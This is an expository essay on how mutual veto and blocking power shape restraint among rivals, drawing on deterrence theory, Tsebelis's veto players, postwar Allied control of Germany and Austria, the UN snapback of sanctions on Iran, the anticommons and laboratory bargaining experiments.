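# Mutual blocking power and stable restraint among rivals

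## What it means for rivals to be able to block each other

Two consuls headed the Roman Republic, serving one-year terms, and either could block the other's military or civil actions. Most decisions therefore needed both to agree. A consul who wanted a campaign that his colleague opposed could argue, trade favours or wait for the year to end, but he could not go ahead alone.

Blocking power is the ability of one party to stop another's action, by law, by physical interference or by withholding something the other needs. When each party can block the others, the arrangement is called a mutual veto. The term covers office-holders, such as the two Roman consuls, who could block each other, as well as rival armies and trading partners. Under a mutual veto, rivals may hold back for a long time, or only until one of them finds an opportunity to act.

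Blocking power appeals to parties that have little reason to trust each other. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterrence from a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that states cannot see one another's intentions and must ultimately rely on their own power. A party that can stop its rival has less need to know what the rival intends, but it still needs to know what the rival is doing because it cannot block an action it has not noticed.

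### Three forms of blocking

A veto is blocking power granted by a rule that makes an action invalid without the holder's consent. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its resolutions, except on procedural matters, and no majority can override that veto. A US president's veto is weaker, because two thirds of both houses of Congress can overturn it. Some heads of state can only delay a law.

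A veto makes a decision legally invalid but does not physically prevent anyone from carrying it out. Rome's tribunes, officials who protected the common citizens, could veto a decree of the Senate. The Senate could still pass the measure, but it then lacked the force of law. A veto is effective only to the extent that officials, judges and soldiers are willing to ignore an invalid order.

Physical interference can work even when nobody respects a rule. During the Second World War, Allied commandos attacked heavy-water plants to delay the German nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon designed by Israel and the United States, sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) sorts military action of this kind by when and where it takes effect. It can remove a capability before the adversary can use it, stop forces on their way to the target, weaken them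 in the fighting, or limit the damage at home afterwards. To stop a rival's unfinished project, a state has to act at the earliest of these points, which usually means reaching into the rival's territory. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, would depend on this kind of interference.

A party that controls a supply can block a rival by withholding it, without invoking a rule or using force. If the only supplier of an essential part stops delivering, the manufacturer has to stop production until it finds a substitute or another seller. In practice, these forms of blocking mix. The Hussites, a religious movement in fifteenth-century Bohemia, cut off a supply by force when they raided territories in central and eastern Europe to keep the inhabitants from providing soldiers to the Hussites' German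 adversaries. A government that requires export licences uses a rule to withhold a supply.

### Denial and punishment

Blocking, or denial, deters a rival by making its action fail, while punishment deters by making the rival suffer afterwards. The political scientist Glenn Snyder worked out this distinction around 1960. Zilincik and Sweijs quote him defining deterrence by denial as having "military forces which can block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains". Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's "intentions", from defence, which reduces the enemy's "capability", as Yamashita quotes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. The same forces can serve both purposes, since an army able to stop an invasion may also discourage the enemy from attempting one.

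In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling draws a similar line between forcible action and the power to hurt. Force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". In one of his examples, American retaliation against the Soviet Union could kill a hundred million people and still be "useless in stopping the Soviet attack". Prison can serve either purpose. Its success in keeping criminals off the streets is measured by how many are behind bars, and its success in frightening people out of crime by how few have to be.

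Rivals can block each other even if neither can overcome the other. Each consul could stop his colleague but not compel him. Two armies dug in on either side of a border may both be strong enough to hold their ground but too weak to take the other's. This is consistent with Schelling's remark that "Two sides cannot both overcome each other with superior strength", though both may be able to hurt each other. He adds that opposing strengths may cancel each other, which allows for mutual blocking. Sabotage is harder to treat as mutual blocking, because a side that strikes first may destroy the other's means of striking back.

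Snyder conceded that "An absolutely sharp distinction between the punishment and denial functions cannot be made". A raid that wrecks a laboratory stops the work and also punishes the owner by destroying property. The two functions still differ in degree. Drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph, Yamashita explains that threats of denial are more likely to be carried out, and that the threatened damage is smaller and easier to estimate. A state that threatens enormous punishment may well hesitate to carry it out, above all if its adversary can retaliate in kind.

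Zilincik and Sweijs add that a state can display its means of denial in exercises, whereas its willingness to punish an attack afterwards is hard to show. Means of denial also remain useful if deterrence fails. India had placed troops in difficult terrain along its Himalayan frontier to deny China any gains there. China attacked anyway in September 1967, gained no ground and withdrew.

These advantages belong mostly to armies that defend their own ground. A state that sabotages a project inside its rival's borders is practising denial too, but it risks retaliation and may hesitate for the same reasons as a state that has threatened to punish.

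### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard games about restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by advancing, whatever the other does, but if both advance, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Suppose each party gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. By advancing, a party therefore gets 5 instead of 3 when its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival advances.

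In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting alone for the stag 0. A hunter does best to wait for the stag if he expects his companion to wait, and to go after a hare otherwise. It is stable for both to wait or for both to go after hares, and which outcome occurs depends on what the hunters expect of each other.

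Blocking power can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a block cuts the lone advancer's payoff from 5 to 2 and changes nothing else, each party does best to hold back when its rival holds back and to advance when its rival advances. Mutual restraint is then self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep to it without an outside enforcer, as long as it expects the other to do the same. If the block also protects the restrained party, raising its payoff from 0 to 2, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

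### A model with two conditions

Those payoffs depend on the assumption that the rival will try to block and will succeed. The following illustrative model drops that assumption and uses hypothetical numbers.

One party can hold back, which leaves it where it is and counts as zero, or it can advance. An advance that nobody blocks brings a gain of g. The rival notices the advance with probability d and, having noticed, blocks it successfully with probability s. The chance that the advance fails is therefore d times s, or ds. A party whose advance fails loses k, which includes the money and effort it has wasted. On average, advancing is worth

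(1 − ds)g − ds·k

and it does not pay when

ds > g / (g + k).

This is the deterrence condition. With g = 10 and k = 5, the right-hand side is 10/15, or about 0.67. If a rival notices four in five advances and stops four in five of those (d = 0.8, s = 0.8), ds is 0.64, which is slightly too low to deter because advancing is still worth 0.4 on average. If s rises to 0.9, ds is 0.72 and advancing is worth −0.8 on average, so the party does better to stay where it is.

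Yamashita credits the political scientist Alexander George with a formula of the same form: deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the aggressor's costs and expected damage, and B is the benefit of attacking. The two inequalities are identical if ds replaces p, k replaces C + R and g replaces B. George's version assumes that the aggressor also loses its gain when retaliation occurs, which suits denial better than punishment. If a punisher notices four advances in five and leaves the aggressor with its gain of 10, it has to inflict harm of more than 12.5 each time it notices an advance to deter it.

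If k is zero, the right-hand side of the deterrence condition equals 1, and no real detector and blocker can exceed that. A party that loses nothing by failing may as well keep trying. Denial therefore deters only when a failed attempt harms the party that makes it, which is one more reason why Snyder could not separate denial cleanly from punishment.

The rival must also be willing to block. Let L be the loss that it avoids by a successful block, and c the cost of attempting one, including any retaliation it expects. It has reason to act only if

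sL > c.

The credibility condition is that sL exceeds c. If L is 10 and s is 0.9, a block is worth attempting when c is 6 but not when c is 12. A party that knows its rival will not attempt a block can treat s as zero, and the deterrence condition then fails however good the rival's equipment is. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes threats that people believe unprompted from threats that somebody has to make believable. He puts the dividing line at the national border, as a "very tentative" approximation. In the model, L is plainly large when a country's own territory is at stake, but there is more room to doubt that sL exceeds c when the country threatens to act abroad.

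The three forms of blocking differ in these quantities. A veto is strong on all of them as long as the rule granting it holds, because the other party has to ask for consent, so d is close to 1, a refusal stops the project, and refusing often does the veto holder little harm. A saboteur may fail to notice the project, fail to stop it, or suffer heavily for trying. A supplier sees the orders it receives but not always what the buyer does with the goods, and when it refuses to deliver, part of c is its own lost sales.

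A mutual veto requires both conditions to hold in both directions, which makes four inequalities. If they hold in one direction only, only one party is restrained.

The model makes the strong assumption that a party neither gains nor loses by holding back. Schelling insists that a threat needs an assurance to go with it, because a victim who will be hurt whatever it does has no reason to comply. Suppose the rival sometimes mistakes a restrained party for an advancing one and blocks it anyway. With s = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, if this happens in more than about 18 per cent of cases, a restrained party loses more on average than the 0.8 it would lose by advancing, so it may as well advance. The default outcome, which is what happens if the parties agree on nothing, matters for the same reason. A party that expects to lose ground by standing still compares advancing with that loss,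 not with zero.

### Durable restraint and temporary calm

Restraint is durable if it continues when power, technology or leadership changes. In the model, this means that the deterrence and credibility conditions would still hold for both parties after any likely change in the underlying quantities. Under temporary calm, the conditions hold at today's values, but a likely change would break one of them. Nobody advances in either case, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of durable restraint unless the underlying quantities changed during it.

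The worked example with s = 0.9 only narrowly satisfies the deterrence condition. Any one of the changes below would make advancing worthwhile.

| Change from g = 10, k = 5, d = 0.8, s = 0.9 | ds | Level that ds must exceed | Average value of advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.67 | −0.80 |
| Blocks succeed less often (s = 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| The rival notices less (d = 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
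| The prize grows (g = 15) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Failure costs less (k = 2) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.36 |

Ordinary developments could bring about each of these changes. A party can hide its project, spread it over several sites, or keep copies so that it loses less in a raid. A fall in detection from 0.80 to 0.74, or a rise in the prize from 10 to about 13, is enough to make an advance worthwhile. The margin widens quickly as blocking becomes nearly certain. With d and s both at 0.95, the prize could grow to about 46 before an advance became worthwhile.

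Some blockers expect only temporary calm. Zilincik and Sweijs describe Israel's practice of "mowing the grass" as destroying Hamas's military capabilities when it has rearmed and tensions seem about to rise. The aim is to deter Hamas temporarily, not to settle the conflict, and Israel has to repeat the attacks each time Hamas rebuilds. A blocker that expects its power to shrink permanently may be tempted to strike while it still can.

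A change of leader can break the credibility condition even when weapons stay the same, if the new leader cares less about the loss a block would prevent or fears retaliation more. Rome's consuls changed every year, but their power to block belonged to the office, so each new pair inherited it in full.

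## What happens when nobody agrees

When the two consuls disagreed about a campaign, the army stayed at home. If Rome had reversed the rule, a campaign would have gone ahead unless both consuls forbade it. Each consul would still have needed his colleague's agreement, but to prevent a war rather than to start one, and a colleague who wanted war could have refused.

A veto protects the default outcome, so it produces restraint only if that outcome is restraint.

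### Tsebelis's theory of veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) defines veto players in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* as the individuals or bodies that must agree before the status quo can change. A new law needs only parliament's agreement in Greece, while in the United States it normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. The status quo is the default in lawmaking because a law stays in force until somebody replaces it.

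Tsebelis compares political systems by the set of changes that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. Policy can move in many directions if the set is large, but cannot move if it is empty.

Suppose two parties have to agree on how strictly to regulate an industry, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first party's ideal point is 0.2 and the second's is 0.7, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal. If the status quo is 0.5, the first party accepts only lower values and the second only higher ones, so the policy stays at 0.5. If the status quo is 0.9, the second party accepts anything between 0.5 and 0.9, because those two values are equally far from 0.7. The first party accepts any reduction, so the policy can move anywhere in that range.

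A third veto player may shrink this range. One with an ideal point of 0.85 accepts only values between 0.8 and 0.9, which cuts the range to a quarter of its width. One with an ideal point of 0.95 rejects every reduction and keeps the policy at 0.9. One with an ideal point of 0.4 makes no difference, because it accepts everything the other two accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".

The distance between the players matters as well as their number. Two veto players lock in every status quo between their ideal points, which in this example is half the scale. If the second party's ideal point moves from 0.7 to 0.9, they lock in 70 per cent of the scale.

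When a change is possible, the outcome depends largely on who proposes it. If the status quo is 0.9 and the proposer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the party at 0.7 would propose 0.7, while the party at 0.2 would propose 0.5, the lowest value the other party would accept.

Tsebelis illustrates the effect of removing vetoes with the European Union. The member governments used to decide unanimously in the Council of Ministers, so each had a veto. The Single European Act, which came into force in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of measures followed, and the governments completed the single market within five years. But they had signed the Act because they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule may explain only part of the change.

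The theory predicts that many vetoes make policy stable. Tsebelis does not call this good or bad, since whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo.

### The evidence from labour laws

Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He examined laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, using an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. In a parliamentary system, the veto players are effectively the governing parties.

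He expected governments to produce fewer significant laws if they contained more parties or if those parties stood further apart. He also expected more laws from governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. A government that differs sharply from the last one inherits laws far from its members' ideal points, like the status quo of 0.9 in the example, so it finds more changes that all its members can accept. The data supported all these expectations.

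Tsebelis reported in 2000 that the link between veto players and the number of laws was stronger in coalitions that needed every member for their majority. This fits the theory, because a party that the government can do without has a weaker veto. But the test covers only one field of law in one decade, and it counts the significant laws governments passed, which is only a rough guide to how far policy moved. Countries with large coalitions may also differ from others in ways that affect lawmaking.

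Applying the theory requires knowing who has a veto in practice, which may differ from what the constitution says. The British monarch must assent to every law but in practice never refuses. A veto that isn't in the constitution may also explain a finding that seems to contradict the theory. The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. Tsebelis answers that ending a filibuster, a senator's attempt to block a bill by prolonging debate, takes three fifths of the Senate, so the minority party usually has a veto in both situations. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the finding was known.

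Absences can create vetoes too. In some procedures, the European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to propose amendments. If a quarter of them are absent, two thirds of those present must agree, and if half are absent, everyone present must. Critics dispute whether every partner in a coalition government has a veto, and Tsebelis himself accepts that a party may put up with a policy it dislikes to avoid a government crisis.

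The theory is harder to apply to rivals that do not share a government. A labour law stays as it is while the parties argue, but an arms programme can keep growing. Applying the theory to such rivals therefore means asking what each may do while there is no agreement.

### Vetoes over actions and vetoes over rules

A veto over actions lets a party stop a rival from doing something, while a veto over rules lets it block a rule that would bind them all. Suppose two countries share a fishing ground. A veto over actions might mean that no boat can sail without both countries' consent, so nobody can fish if they disagree. A veto over rules might mean that a catch limit needs both countries' consent, so both go on fishing without one if they disagree.

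If each party in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier can effectively veto the other's advance, the default is that both hold back and each gets 3. Neither will let the other advance alone, because its own payoff would fall to 0, and neither gains if both advance, because each would then get 1.

Now suppose each party can instead veto a rule against advancing. Without the rule, both advance and get 1. Both would gain from the rule, so they may well agree to it if somebody can enforce it. But suppose one party is ahead and would get 4 from a race in which its rival gets 0. It prefers the race to the 3 it would get under the rule, so it refuses. The weaker party wants the rule, but its veto cannot create one. A veto over actions would have protected the weaker party, because it could have stopped the leader from advancing.

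The same body can have both kinds of veto. The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A permanent member that vetoes an authorisation therefore legally blocks an action, although states sometimes bypass the Council. When it vetoes sanctions against a state that is arming, it blocks a rule and leaves that state free to keep arming.

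When a body cannot agree on new rules, people who do not need its agreement gain influence. Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) links policy stability to greater independence for judges and bureaucrats. Lawmakers who cannot change the law also cannot easily overrule how others apply it.

### Allied control of Germany and Austria

After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France divided Germany and Austria into occupation zones. In Germany, each commander governed his own zone, and the four met in the Allied Control Council to decide questions that affected the whole country. The Council's decisions had to be unanimous, so any power could block a joint decision, but the other three could still act in their own zones.

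The four powers did pass laws together. The Allied Control Council's official gazette, *Amtsblatt Kontrollrat Deutschland* (1947), lists fourteen laws between 28 February and 20 June 1946, on subjects including housing, labour courts, a ban on military construction, and taxes on tobacco and beer. Some joint laws still left part of their application to the zones. For example, a law on official notices in the *Amtsblatt Kontrollrat Deutschland* (1946), signed by all four commanders, gave certain powers to each zone commander.

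The four occupying powers failed to agree on larger questions. France blocked plans for central German administrative departments in 1945. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Allied Control Council in March 1948, and in June the western powers introduced a new currency in their zones without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union introduced another in its own zone and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, because its veto over joint rules could not stop the western reform. By the end of 1949 there were two German states.

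Austria began with almost the same arrangement. The July 1945 agreement, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Austria (Allied Control)* (1946), required unanimity in the Allied Council and gave each commander supreme authority in his zone, subject to joint decisions. The Control Agreement of 28 June 1946 replaced it and changed what happened when the powers disagreed.

The Austrian government now had to submit its laws to the Allied Council. If the Council did not object to an ordinary law within 31 days, the government could publish it and put it into effect. The Council's decisions still had to be unanimous, so it could object only if all four powers agreed, and a single power could no longer block an ordinary law. The agreement set different defaults for other matters.

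| Matter | What happened if the four powers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Austrian laws | They took effect after 31 days |
| Constitutional laws | They did not take effect |
| Reserved matters, such as disarmament and German property | Austria could not act, but each power could act alone in its zone |
| The Control Agreement itself | It stayed in force |

The earlier numbers show how much difference this rule for ordinary laws could make. Suppose two of the powers have ideal points of 0.2 and 0.7, the other two fall in between, and the existing law is at 0.5. If every power has to approve a new law, nothing can replace the existing one. If a new law stands unless every power objects, the government can choose any value up to 0.9. A law at 0.3 survives because the power at 0.2 prefers it to the old one, and a law at 0.8 survives because the power at 0.7 does.

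Austria remained one country, and the occupation ended with the State Treaty of May 1955. The treaty, reproduced in CVCE's *State Treaty for the Re-establishment of an Independent and Democratic Austria*, prohibits political or economic union with Germany. Austria's unity can't be credited to the 31-day rule alone, because Austria and Germany differed in other ways.

Austria had an elected national government that all four powers recognised, while occupied Germany had none. One recommendation in the US State Department's records, from October 1945, was that a provisional government's authority should cover all of Austria and that it should hold free elections by December. Austrians voted that November, seven months before the Control Agreement. The Allies had declared in 1943 that they wanted Austria to be free and independent. Germany was the defeated enemy, with a much larger population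 and more industry to fight over. The powers may have accepted the 31-day rule because they already agreed that Austria should govern itself.

The contrast within Austria is more informative, because it involves the same country and the same four powers. Ordinary laws could pass despite one power's opposition. The powers could still act separately on reserved matters, and the Soviet authorities took over formerly German-owned firms in their zone. Even this contrast is imperfect, because the powers presumably reserved the matters they cared about most.

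### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 the Security Council endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and the European parties wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but under the Council's ordinary procedure, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions or demanded concessions for letting them through.

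Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, removed this possibility by reversing the default. If a party to the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days "unless the Council explicitly votes to keep sanctions relief in place" (UN News, 2025). Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto a resolution to keep the relief. Russia and China, which wanted the relief to continue, could not use their own vetoes to preserve it.

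Both countries had agreed to this in advance. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, whose provisions were to expire after ten years (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, shortly before the resolution expired. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue sanctions relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour, but even with nine it would have failed, because Britain, France and the United States opposed it and each had a veto.

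Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months. Their draft failed by the same margin on 26 September, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next day.

Because the default was reversed, no veto could stop the sanctions from returning, but the threat of their return did not keep Iran within the deal's limits. France's representative told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019 and had exceeded all the limits. China's representative blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and deprived Iran of the economic benefits it had expected. If Iran was already losing those benefits, it had less to fear from the return of UN sanctions. Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance also applies here.

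Russia and China deny that the snapback took place. They say the three European countries had no right to trigger it, and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. A reversed default settles a dispute only if the parties accept that its conditions have been met. In March 2026, Russia and China objected even to a Council meeting on the subject. The Council voted eleven to two, with two abstentions, to hold it, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Russia and China could not veto the meeting because it was a procedural matter.

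They have had more success in blocking the enforcement of the sanctions. The sanctions needed no further vote, but the committee that oversees them needs a chair whom the Council's members accept, and the panel of experts that monitors them needs a mandate. Without agreement, the sanctions continue but the work of the committee and the panel stops. Firmware that disables an AI chip unless all parties renew its licence would also make stopping the default.

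In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. A day later, Russia and China were resisting an attempt to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed a US draft that would have extended the mandate of the expert panel monitoring Iran for a year, although eleven members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The committee still had no chair, and diplomats said Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel.

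Britain's ambassador said after the vote that the sanctions remained fully in force. She compared the veto with Russia's in March 2024, which ended the work of the experts who had monitored sanctions on North Korea for fourteen years. A veto over monitoring leaves sanctions in force but weakens them by making violations harder to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency still reports on Iran's nuclear programme, though it has struggled to carry out inspections.

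## Bargaining when every party can refuse

A party that can block an agreement can demand concessions on something else in return for its consent, a tactic called hold-up. When Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, every existing member had to agree. Turkey withheld its consent for about twenty months. It demanded that Sweden act against Kurdish groups, which was somewhat relevant to the alliance, and pressed the United States to sell it fighter aircraft, which was much less relevant. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, and the US government approved the sale a few days later.

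How much a veto holder can demand for its consent depends on what the others gain from it. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to the other parties and the veto holder loses 1 from it. Any payment between 1 and 10 leaves everyone better off than no agreement, and a stubborn veto holder may get close to 10. If the veto holder would lose 12, the others cannot pay enough, and there is no agreement. Bargaining can also fail when a deal is possible. For example, two veto holders who would each lose only 1 may each demand 6, and the total of 12 is more than the agreement is worth to the others.

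### The anticommons

The legal scholar Michael Heller called property that too many people can keep others from using an "anticommons". His best-known example was Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several owners and agencies held rights over each shop, and a trader needed consent from all of them. Buchanan and Yoon (2000) formally modelled Heller's idea in *Symmetric Tragedies*.

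Suppose that n parties control access to a resource and that a user has to pay every one of them. Each party sets its price without consulting the others, and granting access costs it nothing. If the prices add up to P, use is 1 − P, so everyone uses the resource when it is free and nobody does when P reaches 1. A party that charges p earns

p(1 − P).

If it raises its price slightly, it collects more from each remaining user, which is worth 1 − P per unit of increase, but it loses p on each user who leaves. Its best price balances the two, so p = 1 − P. This holds for every party, so they all charge the same price and P = np. Substituting gives p = 1 − np, and therefore

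p = 1/(n + 1), and use = 1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

| Parties whose consent is needed | Price each charges | Total price | Use | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |

The owners lose as well as the users, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both owners cut their price from 1/3 to 1/4, each would earn 1/8 instead of 1/9. But if only one did so, the other could earn still more by charging 3/8, because the first owner would bear part of the income lost when users leave.

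The same arithmetic applies to a single project whose value to its promoter is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. When the veto holders do not know the value and each names a price, the project goes ahead half the time if there is one veto holder and one-sixth of the time if there are five, even though none of the five wants to stop it.

In a commons, the mirror image of this model, everyone may use a resource and nobody may exclude anyone. If each unit of use is worth 1 minus total use, n self-interested users bring total use to n/(n + 1). For two users that is 2/3, compared with 1/3 in the anticommons, and total value is 0.22 in both cases. Too many rights to exclude can therefore waste as much as too many rights to use. Buchanan and Yoon suggest this helps explain how modern regulatory bureaucracies destroy value. A builder who needs permits from five agencies is in much the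 same position as the Moscow trader.

*The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls the model incorrect even by the standards of neoclassical economics, and disputes that a single owner is the best remedy when the resource is knowledge. The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties set their prices separately. Two owners who can talk could agree on a joint price of 1/2 and share the proceeds. Such an agreement is harder for five owners, and harder still for rivals who distrust each other.

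### Unanimity and vetoes in the laboratory

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a unanimity rule protects each member of a group from harmful decisions but encourages members to hold out for more. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this on 48 students in Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10 per cent each time a proposal failed. Half the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three.

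Under majority rule 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of this gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual players were also more likely under unanimity to reject an offer of about 30 per cent, roughly what they could expect from waiting. They rejected it 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent of the time under majority rule. The two groups behaved alike when offers were higher.

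Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that under majority rule a player who refuses may get nothing next time. In the last ten periods, 78 per cent of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing, while under unanimity nearly every proposal gave each player at least 30 per cent. But holding out earned very little. In the 22 cases the researchers could follow, players who had rejected an average offer of 28 per cent were then offered 32 per cent of a smaller sum, or £5.76 instead of £5.60.

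The difference in passage rates is only just statistically significant, and the test may overstate its significance because it treats votes by the same people as independent. Later work found similar effects. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes an experiment in which players could talk before a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without one. Players talked for longer under unanimity.

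If the sum being divided is likely to grow, the parties can gain by waiting, but a majority may settle too early because its members are sure of their shares now. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* attributes this result to the economists Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo.

A single veto has different effects from a veto for everyone. In *Voting And Vetoing*, Winter (1994) proved that players without a veto earn nothing in his bargaining model. The veto player needs some of the other players' votes but can choose whose, so those players undercut one another. Winter also examined deadlines as a way to curb this power by limiting how long a veto player can wait.

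Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, gave one member of some three-person groups a veto. After a failed proposal, the money to be divided shrank by 5 per cent in some groups and by 50 per cent in others. Groups with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than groups without one. Players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players, and a veto made a proposer considerably more powerful. According to Miller and Vanberg's account, veto players received larger shares whether or not they were proposing.

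### When today's division is tomorrow's default

In all these experiments the bargaining ended once a proposal passed. Rivals usually have to keep dealing with each other, and each agreement is the starting point for the next dispute. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models this situation. Three players divide a fixed sum in every period, and one of them has a veto. Each period, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player accept it. Otherwise the previous division stays in force.

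Suppose the sum is 60 and the current division gives the veto player 40, Anna 20 and Ben nothing. If the players care only about the present, Ben will vote for any division because he has nothing to lose, so the veto player takes all 60 when it is his turn to propose.

Players who care about the future behave differently. Ben may be the next proposer, and he could then offer the veto player the same 40, take Anna's 20 for himself and win the vote. If the veto player already had everything, Ben would have nothing to take. He therefore wants to be paid for giving up this chance. Let δ be the value today of one unit in the next period. In Nunnari's solution, Ben's price is

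δ/(3 − 2δ) × Anna's share.

With δ = 0.5 this is a quarter of 20, so the veto player gives Ben 5, keeps 55 and leaves Anna with nothing. The next time he proposes, he needs only Anna's vote, so he gives her a quarter of Ben's 5 and keeps 58.75. With δ = 0.75 the fraction is a half, and his share rises from 40 to 50 and then to 55. When Anna or Ben proposes in between, they can take from each other but not from him. His share therefore never falls, and it approaches 60 without reaching it.

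The veto player may even accept a temporary loss. If he has 20, Anna 30 and Ben 10, and δ is 0.75, he will accept a proposal from Anna that gives him 15, her 45 and Ben nothing, because Ben will then be willing to vote for a later proposal in return for less.

In this model no compromise lasts. Giving the veto player fewer chances to propose slows his capture of the whole, but only taking away all his chances stops it, and he then keeps whatever he started with. If δ is below 0.6, complete capture is the only stable outcome in any equilibrium, but above about 0.68 there are also equilibria in which all three players keep something permanently. Nunnari rules these out by requiring that small changes in the division have small effects and that proposers choose consistently. Real rivals may not meet either requirement.

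He tested the model on 96 students at the University of California San Diego. Committees of three divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in each round. After every round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was one half in some sessions, to represent less patient players, and three quarters in others, to represent more patient ones. The veto player's average share rose over time, and faster in the less patient committees. Once the veto player held at least two thirds of the tokens, he kept at least that share in the next round 97 or 98 per cent of the time.

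The model predicts that fairly equal divisions, in which every player has at least a quarter, will change immediately, but they survived a round 55 per cent of the time in the less patient committees and 80 per cent in the more patient ones. Even at the higher rate, if it stayed constant, only about a third of these divisions would survive five rounds, compared with nine in ten of those dominated by the veto player.

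### How players without a veto protect one another

*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) uses a similar model and reaches a more hopeful result for players without a veto. Players 1 to 4 hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 of ten indivisible units, and player 5 holds none. A change needs three of the five votes, including that of player 5, who has the only veto.

Player 5 could propose to take everything from players 3 and 4 and leave players 1 and 2 untouched. If the game ended there, players 1 and 2 would have no reason to object. But in the next period, only players 1 and 2 would have anything left for player 5 to take, and players 3 and 4, with nothing to lose, could supply the two votes player 5 needed. Players 1 and 2 foresee this, so they defend the property of players 3 and 4 to protect their own.

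A division is stable in this example if three of the four players without a veto hold equal amounts and the fourth holds nothing, as when those three have 3 each and player 5, who has the veto, has 1. The group must have three members because three refusals are enough to stop any proposal. In general, with n players and k votes needed for a change, a protective group has n − k + 1 members. Its members must hold equal amounts because a poorer player may gain from a richer one's loss, or at least not mind it. If one member loses a unit, others will lose some too, so they all resist the first loss.

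Giving another player a veto can destroy this protection. Suppose player 1, who holds 3 units, acquires a veto. He no longer needs players 2 and 3 to protect his share, and he and player 5 need only one more vote, which player 4, who has nothing, can supply. The two veto players may end up with all ten units. Raising the threshold from three votes to four is also risky, because two players can then block a change by themselves and let the third lose everything.

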